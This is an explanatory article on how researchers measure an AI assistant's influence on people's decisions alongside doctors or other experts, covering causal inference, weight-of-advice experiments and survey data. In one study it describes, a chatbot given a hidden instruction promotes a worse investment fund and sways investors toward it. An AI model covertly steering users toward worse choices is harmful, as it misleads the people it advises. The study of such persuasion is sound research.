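# Measuring an AI assistant's influence on decisions when users also hear from human experts

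## What does it mean to measure one adviser's influence among several?

People who ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for advice about a medicine, an investment or a legal problem often also hear from a human expert, such as a doctor, banker or lawyer. The assistant's marginal influence is the difference its advice makes to the decision, given the other advice the person gets. Psychologists study this influence in laboratory experiments on advice-taking, and economists study it by randomizing access to a chatbot. Courts face a version of the problem when someone blames an AI company for harm to a person who also had other advisers. All three need a definition of influence that works when a person has several advisers.

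### How often the advisers overlap

Several US pollsters have measured how many people consult both chatbots and health professionals. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026. It found that 32% had turned to a chatbot for physical or mental health advice in the past year, and 80% had sought such information from a health professional. Those two shares alone do not show how often people consult both about the same problem, since a person may ask a chatbot about sleep and a doctor about a knee. But among people who had used a chatbot for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used one for mental health.

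People also go from the doctor to the chatbot. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a survey of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup and West Health ran in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 59% said they used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% said they did so afterward, so at least 15% must have given both answers. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, from June 2026, reports that 22% of all US adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. It also reports that 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor at all, which makes it harder to treat the two advisers as separate.

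In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, Gallup and West Health asked people directly whether advice from AI had led them, in the past 30 days, to skip a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Fourteen percent of recent users said yes. To answer, they had to compare what they did with what they would have done without asking the assistant, which they could not observe. The 14% therefore measures how many people believed the advice had this effect, which may differ from how many it actually affected.

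### Two possible decisions, one observation

Statisticians define a causal effect using the same comparison. Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether to stop a medicine. Hernán and Robins (2020), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, use the term potential outcomes for the decision the patient would make with the advice and the decision the same patient would make without it. The advice has a causal effect on this patient if the two decisions differ. If the patient would stop either way, the advice has no effect, even if the assistant recommended stopping.

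Only one of the two decisions ever happens, so nobody can observe the effect of the advice on a particular person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A researcher could ask the patient twice, before and after the advice, but would have to assume that the answer would have stayed the same without it. Holland discusses this kind of solution with the example of a light switch. Most people who flick a switch and see the light change will think the switch changed it, which assumes that the light was not about to change by itself. Someone who had just watched the light flicker for no reason would be less sure. The assumption is less safe for patients, because they go on thinking about their medicine whether or not anybody advises them. Laboratory studies that compute a weight of advice make a similar assumption in a more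 controlled setting. The weight is how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

The alternative is to estimate an average effect rather than the effect on an individual. If some patients get the advice and comparable patients do not, the difference between the two groups' rates of stopping estimates this average. Because it is a net figure, an average of 20 percentage points could mean that the advice persuades 20 in every 100 patients to stop, or that it persuades 23 and deters 3 who would otherwise have stopped. It is harder to determine whether the advice changed a particular patient's decision, but that question arises whenever somebody has to assign responsibility for a single decision.

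Holland also argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The effect of the assistant's advice is therefore undefined until researchers specify what the patient would have had instead. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine, so for many people the realistic alternative to an assistant is a page of search results, possibly with an AI summary at the top. Advice that changes many decisions compared with no advice may change few compared with a search. When there is a second adviser, researchers also have to specify what that adviser is doing.

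### The four-cell example

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. The assistant urges the patient to stop, and the doctor advises against it. Each number below is an invented probability that the patient stops.

| | No assistant | Assistant urges stopping | Assistant's marginal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Doctor advises against stopping | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
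| Doctor's marginal influence | −15 points | −25 points | Interaction: −10 points |

The assistant's advice raises the chance of stopping by 30 points when the doctor doesn't advise and by 20 points when the doctor does. The difference between these two effects, 20 − 30 = −10 points, is called the interaction. Because the effect depends on whether the doctor also advises, the assistant's influence has no single value. More data would not produce one, since the table already contains the true chances by stipulation.

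Hernán and Robins define interaction by imagining that someone sets both treatments at once. Each patient then has four potential decisions, one for each combination of advisers, and we observe only one of them. The definition treats the two advisers equally, so the interaction is also −10 when we read down the columns instead of across the rows. The doctor lowers the chance of stopping by 15 points when the assistant is absent and by 25 when the assistant encourages stopping.

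The table also shows why comparing only the groups with neither adviser and with both can mislead. With neither adviser, 20% of patients stop, and with both, 25% do. That 5-point difference might suggest that advice hardly matters, although each adviser shifts the rate by 15 to 30 points, in opposite directions. There is also no single correct way to divide the 5 points between the advisers, because each one's share depends on which is counted first. Counting the assistant first gives it +30 and the doctor −25, while counting the doctor first gives the doctor −15 and the assistant +20.

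Even the sign of the interaction depends on the unit. The assistant raises the chance of stopping from 20% to 50% when there is no doctor and from 5% to 25% when there is one. A doctor's involvement therefore cuts the assistant's influence by a third in percentage points (from 30 to 20) but doubles it as a ratio (from 2.5 to 5). VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, show a similar reversal in real data on lung cancer, where smoking and asbestos together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects but multiply it by less than the product. They also point out that if two exposures both have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales, so reporting only that an interaction exists adds little.

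Their case for using differences is practical, and it also applies to advice. A difference converts directly into a number of people. The assistant's advice produces 30 extra decisions to stop among 100 patients without a doctor, and 20 among 100 patients with one. A health service that has money to warn only one group about the assistant would do better, other things equal, to warn the patients without a doctor, whereas comparing ratios would lead it to warn the other group.

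The four cells are harder to fill with real data than with invented numbers, because people who see a doctor differ from people who do not. In KFF's poll, 21% of adults under 30 had used a chatbot for physical health and then not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. A study that compared the assistant's effect in patients with and without a doctor would therefore partly be comparing older people with younger ones. Hernán and Robins call it effect modification when a treatment's effect differs between groups, for whatever reason. Interaction means that changing the doctor's involvement for the same patients would change the assistant's effect, and showing this requires stronger evidence.

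### How many people consult the assistant at all

The 20-point figure applies to patients who get the assistant's advice. Many do not, even when it is free and easy to access. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of those patients used it. The share of people who get the assistant's advice is the consultation rate.

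In the invented example, if 17 of every 100 patients who see the doctor also consult the assistant, those 17 each have a 25% chance of stopping and the other 83 each have a 5% chance. Overall, 8.4% stop, compared with 5% without the assistant. The assistant therefore raises the group average by 3.4 percentage points, which is 17% of the 20-point increase among patients who consult it.

The two figures can change independently. KFF (2026) found in a May poll that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. If the consultation rate in the example rose by as much, the group average would move by 5.8 points, even if the advice were no more persuasive than before. A report that "AI's influence on patients has grown by 70%" would then be correct for the group as a whole, but the effect on each patient who consults the AI would not have changed.

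The gap is just as wide in real data. In the hospital experiment, offering patients the chatbot lowered the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. Among patients who used it because they were offered it, Chen and colleagues estimate a reduction of 27 points. Someone who quotes either number without saying which patients it covers could make the same trial sound minor or dramatic.

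Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, build this separation into a mathematical model, with one parameter for the probability that a client consults a personal AI and another for its relative influence when the client does. They also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants. In ten of the rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see a recommendation labelled as coming from a personal AI. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% of rounds with ten-character codes. The codes grew longer as the game went on, so fatigue or the change of tasks may account for part of the drop.

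The spread between participants matters more here than the averages. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the recommendation in those ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people consulted in neither, 29 in both and only 12 in one. If everyone had been equally likely to consult, and each round were independent, many more than 12 would have consulted in just one. This suggests that people who consult differ to some extent from those who don't. Multiplying 17% by 20 points is valid only if 20 points is the effect among people who consult, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

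### When the expert can respond

In the table, the doctor gives the same advice whatever the assistant has said. Real doctors hear about the assistant from their patients and may change their advice. This raises two questions about the assistant's influence that are easy to confuse.

The assistant's influence can mean two things. The first is how much the assistant changes the decision if the doctor gives the same advice they would have given anyway, which is 20 points in the example. The second is how much the decision changes in total when the patient consults the assistant and the doctor reacts as doctors normally do. The four cells are not enough to calculate this total, because it depends on the doctor's reaction.

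Suppose that in one case out of five the doctor hears what the assistant advised, drops the objection and leaves the choice to the patient. If a silent doctor has the same effect as no doctor, a fifth of the patients now have a 50% chance of stopping and the rest have a 25% chance. That comes to 30% overall, against 5% without the assistant, so the effect is 25 points instead of 20. If the doctor instead argues back well enough to return the chance of stopping to 5%, the effect is zero. The assistant's advice is the same in both cases, and its effect would be 20 points in both if the doctor's advice were held fixed.

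In Hernán and Robins's notation, Y(a, e) is the patient's decision when researchers set both the assistant's advice, a, and the expert's advice, e. If they set only the assistant's advice, the decision is Y(a, E), where E is whatever the expert advises. If the expert reacts to the assistant, E changes when a does. To answer the fixed-expert question, researchers have to control both advisers, for instance by scripting the expert's words in a laboratory. They can answer the responsive-expert question by randomizing access to the assistant and leaving the expert alone.

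Physicians in the hospital experiment were free to react to what patients told them, and physicians write the prescriptions, so the 27-point reduction is a total effect that includes everything they did differently. A hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs this total effect, because its doctors will react too. A developer who wants to know how persuasive the advice is by itself needs the effect with the expert's behavior held fixed. Estimating how much of a total effect passes through the expert requires further assumptions and separate methods.

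Liu and Sinchaisri's model is the clearest example of how far apart the two answers can be. In it, an adviser wants the client's final estimate to land on a target, can predict what the AI will recommend, and shifts their own recommendation in the opposite direction. If every client consults the AI, the adviser can fully offset its recommendation, and final estimates land on the target, just as they do if no client consults it. A researcher comparing those two situations would find no effect, even though every client in the first gave the AI's recommendation some weight.

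When only some clients consult the AI, the adviser has to choose one recommendation without knowing which clients did. Clients who consulted the AI end up short of the target, on the AI's side of it. Clients who didn't consult it overshoot, because the adviser's recommendation compensates for AI advice they never received. The AI has then changed the decisions of people who never used it. The simple definition of a potential outcome rules out this kind of spillover because, as Hernán and Robins note, it assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what treatment other people get. Whether doctors and bankers compensate in this way is an empirical question. In the model, they can forecast the AI's output well and know precisely how much clients trust it, but a busy doctor may be able to do neither.

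### Why the share who follow the advice is not the influence

The easiest number to collect is the share of people who did what the assistant advised. This share tends to be high. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and co-authors in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high.

In the example, 25% of the patients with both advisers follow the assistant and stop the medicine. But 5% would have stopped with the doctor alone, so the assistant's influence is 20 percentage points. The share who follow the assistant includes both patients who stopped because of its advice and patients who would have stopped anyway. Without the doctor, that share is 50% and the assistant's influence is 30 points.

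The error grows when the advisers agree. In the example, 95% of patients stay on the medicine with the doctor's advice alone. If the assistant also recommended staying on it, at least 95% would "follow" the assistant, unless its advice backfired, but the advice could not move the average by more than 5 points. An assistant that repeats the doctor's advice would therefore score far higher on this measure than the one that contradicts the doctor, which scores 25% even though it moves the average by 20 points.

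The share of followers doesn't answer the responsive-expert question either. A patient who stops counts as a follower whether the doctor gave way after hearing about the assistant or the patient had already decided a month earlier. A patient who doesn't stop counts as a non-follower whether the doctor successfully argued back or the patient never took the assistant seriously. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with similar patients who had access to the same doctor but did not get the assistant's advice.

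## How do experiments measure the weight a person gives to advice?

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice by having a person answer a question, see another answer, and then answer again, so that they can compare the person's two answers. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system and usually trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The judge is the person making the decision, and the advisor is the person or system that supplies the other answer. Much of the laboratory evidence on how people use advice from AI comes from this method.

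### One trial, step by step

In a typical experiment, described by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. For each question, they gave a first estimate, received another estimate as advice, and then gave a final estimate. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60) for taking part, plus one shekel for every estimate that was more accurate than average. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, point out that the students received the advice whether they wanted it or not and could not talk to the adviser.

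The researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 130, the person has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice. Dividing by the distance between the first estimate and the advice lets researchers average over questions in different units, such as years, dollars and calories.

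### The average weight, and how much it varies

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. In the example above, a person who gave the advice that weight would make a final estimate of about 123.

The interval is narrow because there are so many studies, but it describes only the average, and individual results vary much more. Bailey and colleagues estimate variances of 0.012 within studies and 0.015 between them, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about a third of them lie below 0.23 or above 0.55. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard weight to a new assistant.

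Some of this variation depends on what people hear about the adviser. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. An assistant's influence could therefore change with its reputation even if its advice stayed the same. It is harder to say whether people also recognise good advice without being told, because Bailey and colleagues could determine how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the results.

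The true average may be a little below 0.39, because the lopsided pattern of results suggests that some studies that found low weights were never published.

### Why people stay close to their first estimate

If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best strategy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Psychologists use the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to give advice less weight than this.

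The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are relative to each other. If their estimates are unbiased and independent, the best weight is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. If the judge's variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and a weight of 0.39 would be far too low. If the adviser's variance is three times the judge's, the best weight is 0.25, and 0.39 would be too high. The weight alone therefore cannot show whether people trust an assistant too little or too much.

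Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, experiments that present advice as a bare number may understate the influence of a chatbot that explains itself at length. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* adds another mechanism, anchoring, in which people start from their own number and adjust it too little. Discounting may also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that trusting people too easily can harm participants in their lives outside the laboratory.

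Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested what happens when people have no opinion of their own to protect. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half the students gave a first estimate and then saw estimates from five other people. The other half saw six people's estimates without knowing what the food was, because the researchers had replaced its name with a letter.

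Students who knew which food they were judging kept their own first estimate in 52.5% of cases, while students who saw only a letter settled on the first estimate in their list in only 12.3%. The students who saw only a letter were also more accurate, missing by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who knew the food. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar drug may resemble the students who saw only a letter, and so may rely on the advice more than the average weight suggests.

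### A test with real money

Løhre and Halkjelsvik found a natural version of the judge-advisor system on Norwegian television. In the game show *Alle mot 1*, a contestant competes against the viewers' average guess on questions such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. The contestant gives an estimate and can then ask for advice and change the estimate. The prize can reach 100,000 kroner, about $10,000 at the time.

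Over five seasons of the show, 49 contestants received advice on 147 judgments and gave it an average weight of 0.58, meaning they moved 58% of the way toward the advice. The average laboratory participant moves 39% of the way. The higher stakes may be one reason for the difference, but contestants also sat in front of an audience, spoke to some of their advisers in person, and decided when to ask for advice. They asked more often when more money was at stake.

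The advice also differed. It came from two or three friends or relatives, two or three celebrities, or the average guess in the contestant's hometown, which usually combined hundreds or thousands of people's guesses. When advice is the average of four people's estimates, a person who counts their own estimate equally with each of the other four gives the advice a weight of 0.8, so a weight of 0.58 can still be too low. In practice, the advice hardly improved the contestants' accuracy.

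Løhre and Halkjelsvik did not control who received which advice, so they cannot separate these explanations. They also describe a study by Pálfi and co-authors which suggests that money is not essential. General practitioners saw realistic but invented patients, along with a cancer risk calculated by a validated algorithm. With nothing at stake, the doctors gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54.

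The most relevant difference for AI assistants may be that the contestants asked for the advice, since people who open a chatbot have also chosen to consult it. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but fewer than 5% of their studies addressed the question.

### What the weight can miss

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) dropped 116 of 2,610 answers for this reason. A patient who already wants to stop a medicine, and whose assistant agrees, may resist a doctor's objection more firmly, but the weight of advice does not measure that effect. The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, a final estimate of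 104 gives a weight of 2, and a final estimate of 98 gives −1.

Researchers must also decide how to handle weights below 0 or above 1. Suppose two people start at 100 and receive advice of 160. One moves to 130, and the other moves away from the advice, to 70. Their average weight depends on how the researcher treats the second person's negative weight.

| Treatment of the person who moved away | That person's weight | Average of the two |
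|---|---|---|
| Keep the negative value | −0.5 | 0 |
| Set it to zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drop the person | none | 0.5 |
| Count the distance moved and ignore its direction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Studies differ in how they treat weights below 0 or above 1. Fu and Hanaki keep negative values, while Bailey and colleagues describe setting them to zero as typical and note that this biases the average upward. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excludes cases outside the range. The formula in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances and reduces weights above 1 to 1. The choice makes little difference when few answers fall outside the range, as in the *Vigilant conservatism* experiment, where only 3% did. It could make a large difference when some users distrust an assistant enough to do the opposite of what it recommends.

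Even when every weight falls between 0 and 1, different behaviour can produce the same average. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the example of a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it 30% of the time. That person's average weight is 0.3, the same as for someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice.

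The number of decisions that advice changes depends not only on the average weight people give it, but also on how the weights are distributed and on the threshold at which each person acts. Suppose ten people start at 100, receive advice of 160, and will act only if their final estimate is above 140. If all ten give the advice a weight of 0.3, they finish at 118 and nobody acts. If seven ignore it and three adopt it fully, the average weight is still 0.3, but three people act. With a threshold of 110, all ten act in the first case and three in the second.

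Love and colleagues describe earlier work by Soll and Larrick in which the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. In their own experiment, 89 people repeatedly judged the mix of blue and orange in a display with the help of a machine's recommendation, and most of them compromised. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and people fairly rarely adopted the advice outright, but in some studies they rejected it more often than they compromised.

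Fu and Hanaki's analysis suggests that people decide whether to use advice and how far to follow it in partly separate steps. Their participants were more likely to use advice that was far from their first estimate, but those who used it moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it when the distance was large.

Asking for a first estimate may also change what people do next, since they may defend a number once they have stated it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel ran a second experiment in which students saw the name of the food together with six estimates and gave only a final answer. Their average error was 76.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for students who had stated a first estimate. This fits with people forming an estimate in their heads anyway. But the comparison is across two experiments, and equal accuracy does not prove that both groups gave the advice equal weight. Most students also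 have some idea of how many calories are in an orange, whereas a patient may have no figure in mind for the risk of stopping a medicine until a researcher asks for one.

Some of the change between the two answers might have happened without the advice, because people had longer to think. To measure this, researchers need a group that answers twice without advice. If people in that group moved from 100 to 110 on average, only 20 of the 30 units in the original example would be due to the advice, and the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

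### Decisions with only two options

People can't move partway toward the advice in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a medicine, so these decisions need a different measure. If researchers record a choice before and after the advice, they can calculate a switching rate, which is the share of people who change to the advised option among those who first chose the other one. Love and colleagues note that a yes-or-no response cannot distinguish strong trust from moderate trust. The switching rate also leaves out everyone who agreed with the advice from the start and, like the weight, counts changes that come from rethinking as influence.

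If researchers randomly assign some participants to receive no advice, they don't need to record anyone's initial choice. They can calculate the marginal influence directly as the difference between the groups with and without advice.

They can also divide that difference by the share of people who would not have chosen the advised option without the advice. The result is a persuasion rate, which is more like the weight of advice. In the patient example without a doctor, the assistant raises the share who stop from 20% to 50%. Out of every 100 patients, 80 would have continued without its advice. If the advice deters nobody from stopping, it persuades 30 of those 80, or 37.5%. When the doctor advises against stopping, it persuades 20 of the 95 who would otherwise have continued, or 21%.

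### Does advice from AI get more weight than advice from people?

Early studies disagreed about whether people favor advice from algorithms or from humans. Love and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Dietvorst and co-authors found that people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and co-authors reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to numerical advice from an algorithm than from a person.

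In 2021 Gaube and co-authors gave physicians identical diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI, but incorrect advice led to worse diagnoses under either label. People's opinion of an adviser can therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

More recent work with the same kind of design supports algorithm appreciation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two studies in which participants saw identical advice under different labels. Participants discounted the advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they received feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should have produced aversion.

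Changing only the label on the advice isolates people's reaction to its source. In practice, an assistant and a person also give different advice, and Fu and Hanaki's experiment varied both the source and the advice. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles each and estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. One group then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4, and another saw one from a fellow student. In sessions held in 2023 and 2024 with 87 students, participants gave an average weight of 0.592 to ChatGPT's estimates and 0.326 to fellow students' estimates.

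The accuracy of the advice explains little of this difference, because ChatGPT's estimates and the students' were both wrong by about 28 percentage points on average. Participants also saw only ChatGPT's number, with no argument for it. Rethinking distorts this comparison less than it would a single average, because both groups had the same opportunity to reconsider.

However, a fellow student is a poor substitute for a doctor or banker. In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students, some of whom received estimates from academic linguists. Participants gave the linguists' advice an average weight of 0.551, slightly more than the 0.505 for ChatGPT and more than the 0.322 for earlier students. The linguists' estimates were nonetheless wrong by about 31 points on average, and the linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate.

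The weight people gave to ChatGPT's advice had fallen from 0.592 in the earlier sessions to 0.505 on the same task. If Fu and Hanaki had compared the experts with the earlier ChatGPT group, they would have concluded that people rely more on ChatGPT than on experts. They suspect that beliefs about AI had changed, although they had also moved a questionnaire earlier in the experiment. In either case, the weight people give to an assistant can change within a year or two, so only comparisons made at the same time are reliable.

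### What comparison groups add

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a choice between two options and included people who received no advice. Participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged more for each purchase, and the other charged more for withdrawals. For any amount invested, one of the funds paid more whatever the market did, but it took some arithmetic to work out which.

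Some participants chatted with GPT-5 mini, which had a hidden instruction to promote either the better fund or the worse one, chosen at random. The chatbot appeared as a neutral adviser in some conversations and as a service from the participant's bank in others. Other participants chatted with a human, who earned £2.50 if the participant chose the fund the human had to promote. The table shows how many participants chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

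| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human without financial training required | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of investors who chose the better fund by 23.6 points when instructed to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. Averaged over both instructions, about 61% of investors with the neutral chatbot chose the better fund, close to the 63.7% without advice. A study that measured only the average quality of decisions could have concluded that the chatbot had almost no influence.

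The share of people who followed the advice would also be a misleading measure of influence, as in the patient example. It was 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 65.6% when it promoted the worse one, but the chatbot changed more decisions in the second case. The persuasion rate was also higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund. If nobody reacted against the advice, the chatbot persuaded about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund and about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one.

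Bad advice swayed even people who chose well on their own. Among investors who had put larger amounts into the fund, 87.7% chose the better provider when they received no advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one.

Paid human advisers moved people in the same directions as the chatbots, but less far. The evidence for this difference is strong for the lay advisers, who advised 600 investors, but much weaker for the professionals, who advised only 200. When both promoted the better fund, the chatbots moved investors 6.4 points more than the professionals did, a difference that was only marginally significant. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

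The comparisons with the no-advice group also need some caution because Greubel and colleagues ran the treatments on different days, partly because they had to match investors with human advisers in real time. The fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random, so the gaps in the last column come from a randomized comparison. The effects of 23.6 and 29.3 points also assume that similar people took part on different days. Adjusting for differences between participants changed them only slightly, to 21.6 and 30.2 points.

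None of the investors heard from both a chatbot and a human. With no adviser, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That share was 34.4% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund and 80.1% when a lay adviser promoted the better one. Calculating how these two effects interact would also require the share among investors who heard from both advisers.

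## How does an assistant's influence change when a human also gives advice?

When a person hears from both an assistant and a human expert, researchers can extend the weight of advice by giving each adviser a separate weight:

final estimate = w0 × first estimate + wA × assistant's advice + wE × expert's advice

The three weights add up to one, and w0 is the weight the person gives their own first estimate. If the person first estimates 100, the assistant advises 160, and the expert advises 70, then equal weights of one third give a final estimate of 110.

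### From weights to marginal influence

The weight wA does not measure the assistant's marginal influence, which depends on where the person would have finished with the expert alone. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the weights from how precise the person believes each source to be. Under their rule, a person who trusts an adviser as much as their own judgment gives that adviser a weight of 1/2 if there is no other adviser, and 1/3 if there is a second one they trust equally. The table applies this rule to the person above.

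| Expert's advice | Final estimate without the assistant | Final estimate when the assistant advises 160 | Assistant's marginal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| 70 | 85 | 110 | +25 |
| 160 | 130 | 140 | +10 |

The assistant's weight is 1/3 in both rows with an expert, but its marginal influence is 25 units when the expert disagrees and 10 when the expert agrees. Under this rule, marginal influence is the weight multiplied by the distance between the assistant's advice and the estimate the person would have made without it. That distance is 75 units when the expert disagrees and 30 when the expert agrees.

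The person trusts the assistant equally in every row, but the assistant's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when an expert also advises. A drop in weight when a second adviser is added is therefore not evidence of lower trust.

### Why agreement hides each adviser's weight

Suppose the first estimate is 100, the assistant and the expert both advise 160, and the final estimate is 145. The person has moved 45 of the 60 units, so the assistant's weight (wA) and the expert's weight (wE) sum to 0.75. The assistant's weight could be 0.75 and the expert's zero, or the reverse, or anything in between. If the two advisers always agreed, recruiting more participants would not separate the weights, because only their sum could be calculated from each person's estimates.

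A question on which the assistant and the expert disagree provides the second equation needed to separate their weights. Suppose the same person starts at 100, the assistant advises 160, the expert advises 130, and the person finishes at 130. Then 60wA + 30wE = 30. Since the two weights sum to 0.75, wA = 0.25 and wE = 0.5. More generally, Liu and Sinchaisri state that the distances from the first estimate to the two pieces of advice must not be collinear. The weights therefore cannot be separated if the expert always agrees with the assistant or always recommends exactly half the change that the assistant recommends.

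This calculation assumes that the person uses the same weights on both questions, which may be wrong if people treat advisers differently when they conflict. Researchers can avoid this assumption by withholding the assistant's advice from a randomly chosen half of the participants, which lets them measure its marginal influence without estimating the separate weights. If final answers average 140 among people who hear only the expert and 145 among people who hear both, the assistant's marginal influence is 5 units.

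Agreement between advisers may also affect how sure people are of their decisions. Budescu and Rantilla (2000), in *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, modelled a person who combines several experts' forecasts of an event's probability. In the model, confidence in the combined forecast falls as its perceived variance rises, so it depends on how many experts there are, how much their information overlaps and how far apart their opinions are. Two experiments supported the model's main predictions. A patient whose doctor and assistant agree might make the same decision as with the doctor alone but hold to it more firmly, and none of the weights would measure that change.

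### What people do when advisers conflict

In some settings, a weighted average describes fairly well how people combine advice. *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions* reports two experiments in which a weighted average of the advisers' opinions fitted people's final estimates. The weights depended on how much information each adviser had and how accurate that adviser's earlier forecasts had been.

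*Combining advice* (Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, 2004) found that, in other settings, people discount an opinion that lies far from the others. Feedback could easily strengthen this habit, but training people out of it was harder. With only one assistant and one expert, neither can differ from a majority of advisers, so the person's own opinion may determine which one seems extreme.

In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky had 170 students estimate the dates of historical events, see two, four or eight other students' estimates, and then revise their own. The students kept their first estimate in 38% to 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of first estimates were correct. When they saw four or eight opinions, their answers best matched a rule Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming, which is to drop the one or two opinions furthest from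 one's own and average the rest. When they saw two, taking the middle of those two and their own first estimate fitted about as well as trimming.

If patients do the same with an assistant and a doctor, their initial leaning will partly determine which adviser influences them more. A patient who already wants to stop a medicine would discount the doctor's advice to continue, while one who wants to continue would discount the assistant's advice to stop. The assistant's average influence would then depend on how many patients lean each way, as well as on how persuasive its advice is.

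In a second experiment, 75 students saw one estimate close to their own and another three times as far away. They gave their own first estimate an average weight of 0.71, whereas weighting all three estimates equally would have given it 0.33. The more knowledgeable half gave it 0.83 and the less knowledgeable half 0.60.

On half the questions, the two pieces of advice lay on opposite sides of the student's first estimate. In one of these arrangements, students gave their first estimate an average weight of 1.01, which means that on average they did not move toward the advice. They may have ignored both advisers, or they may have used both and given the nearer advice three times the weight of the farther, in which case the two influences would cancel and leave the estimate unchanged.

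Yaniv and Milyavsky warn that estimated weights become unstable when the advisers' opinions are correlated, even if the advisers never agree exactly. In their own results for the less knowledgeable students, for example, the nearer advice had a larger ordinary regression weight than the farther advice but scored lower on a measure of each adviser's unique contribution. They also cite evidence that people may give less weight to all the information they receive when it is inconsistent, so a conflict between advisers could make people rely more on their own first opinion.

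### An experiment with two AIs

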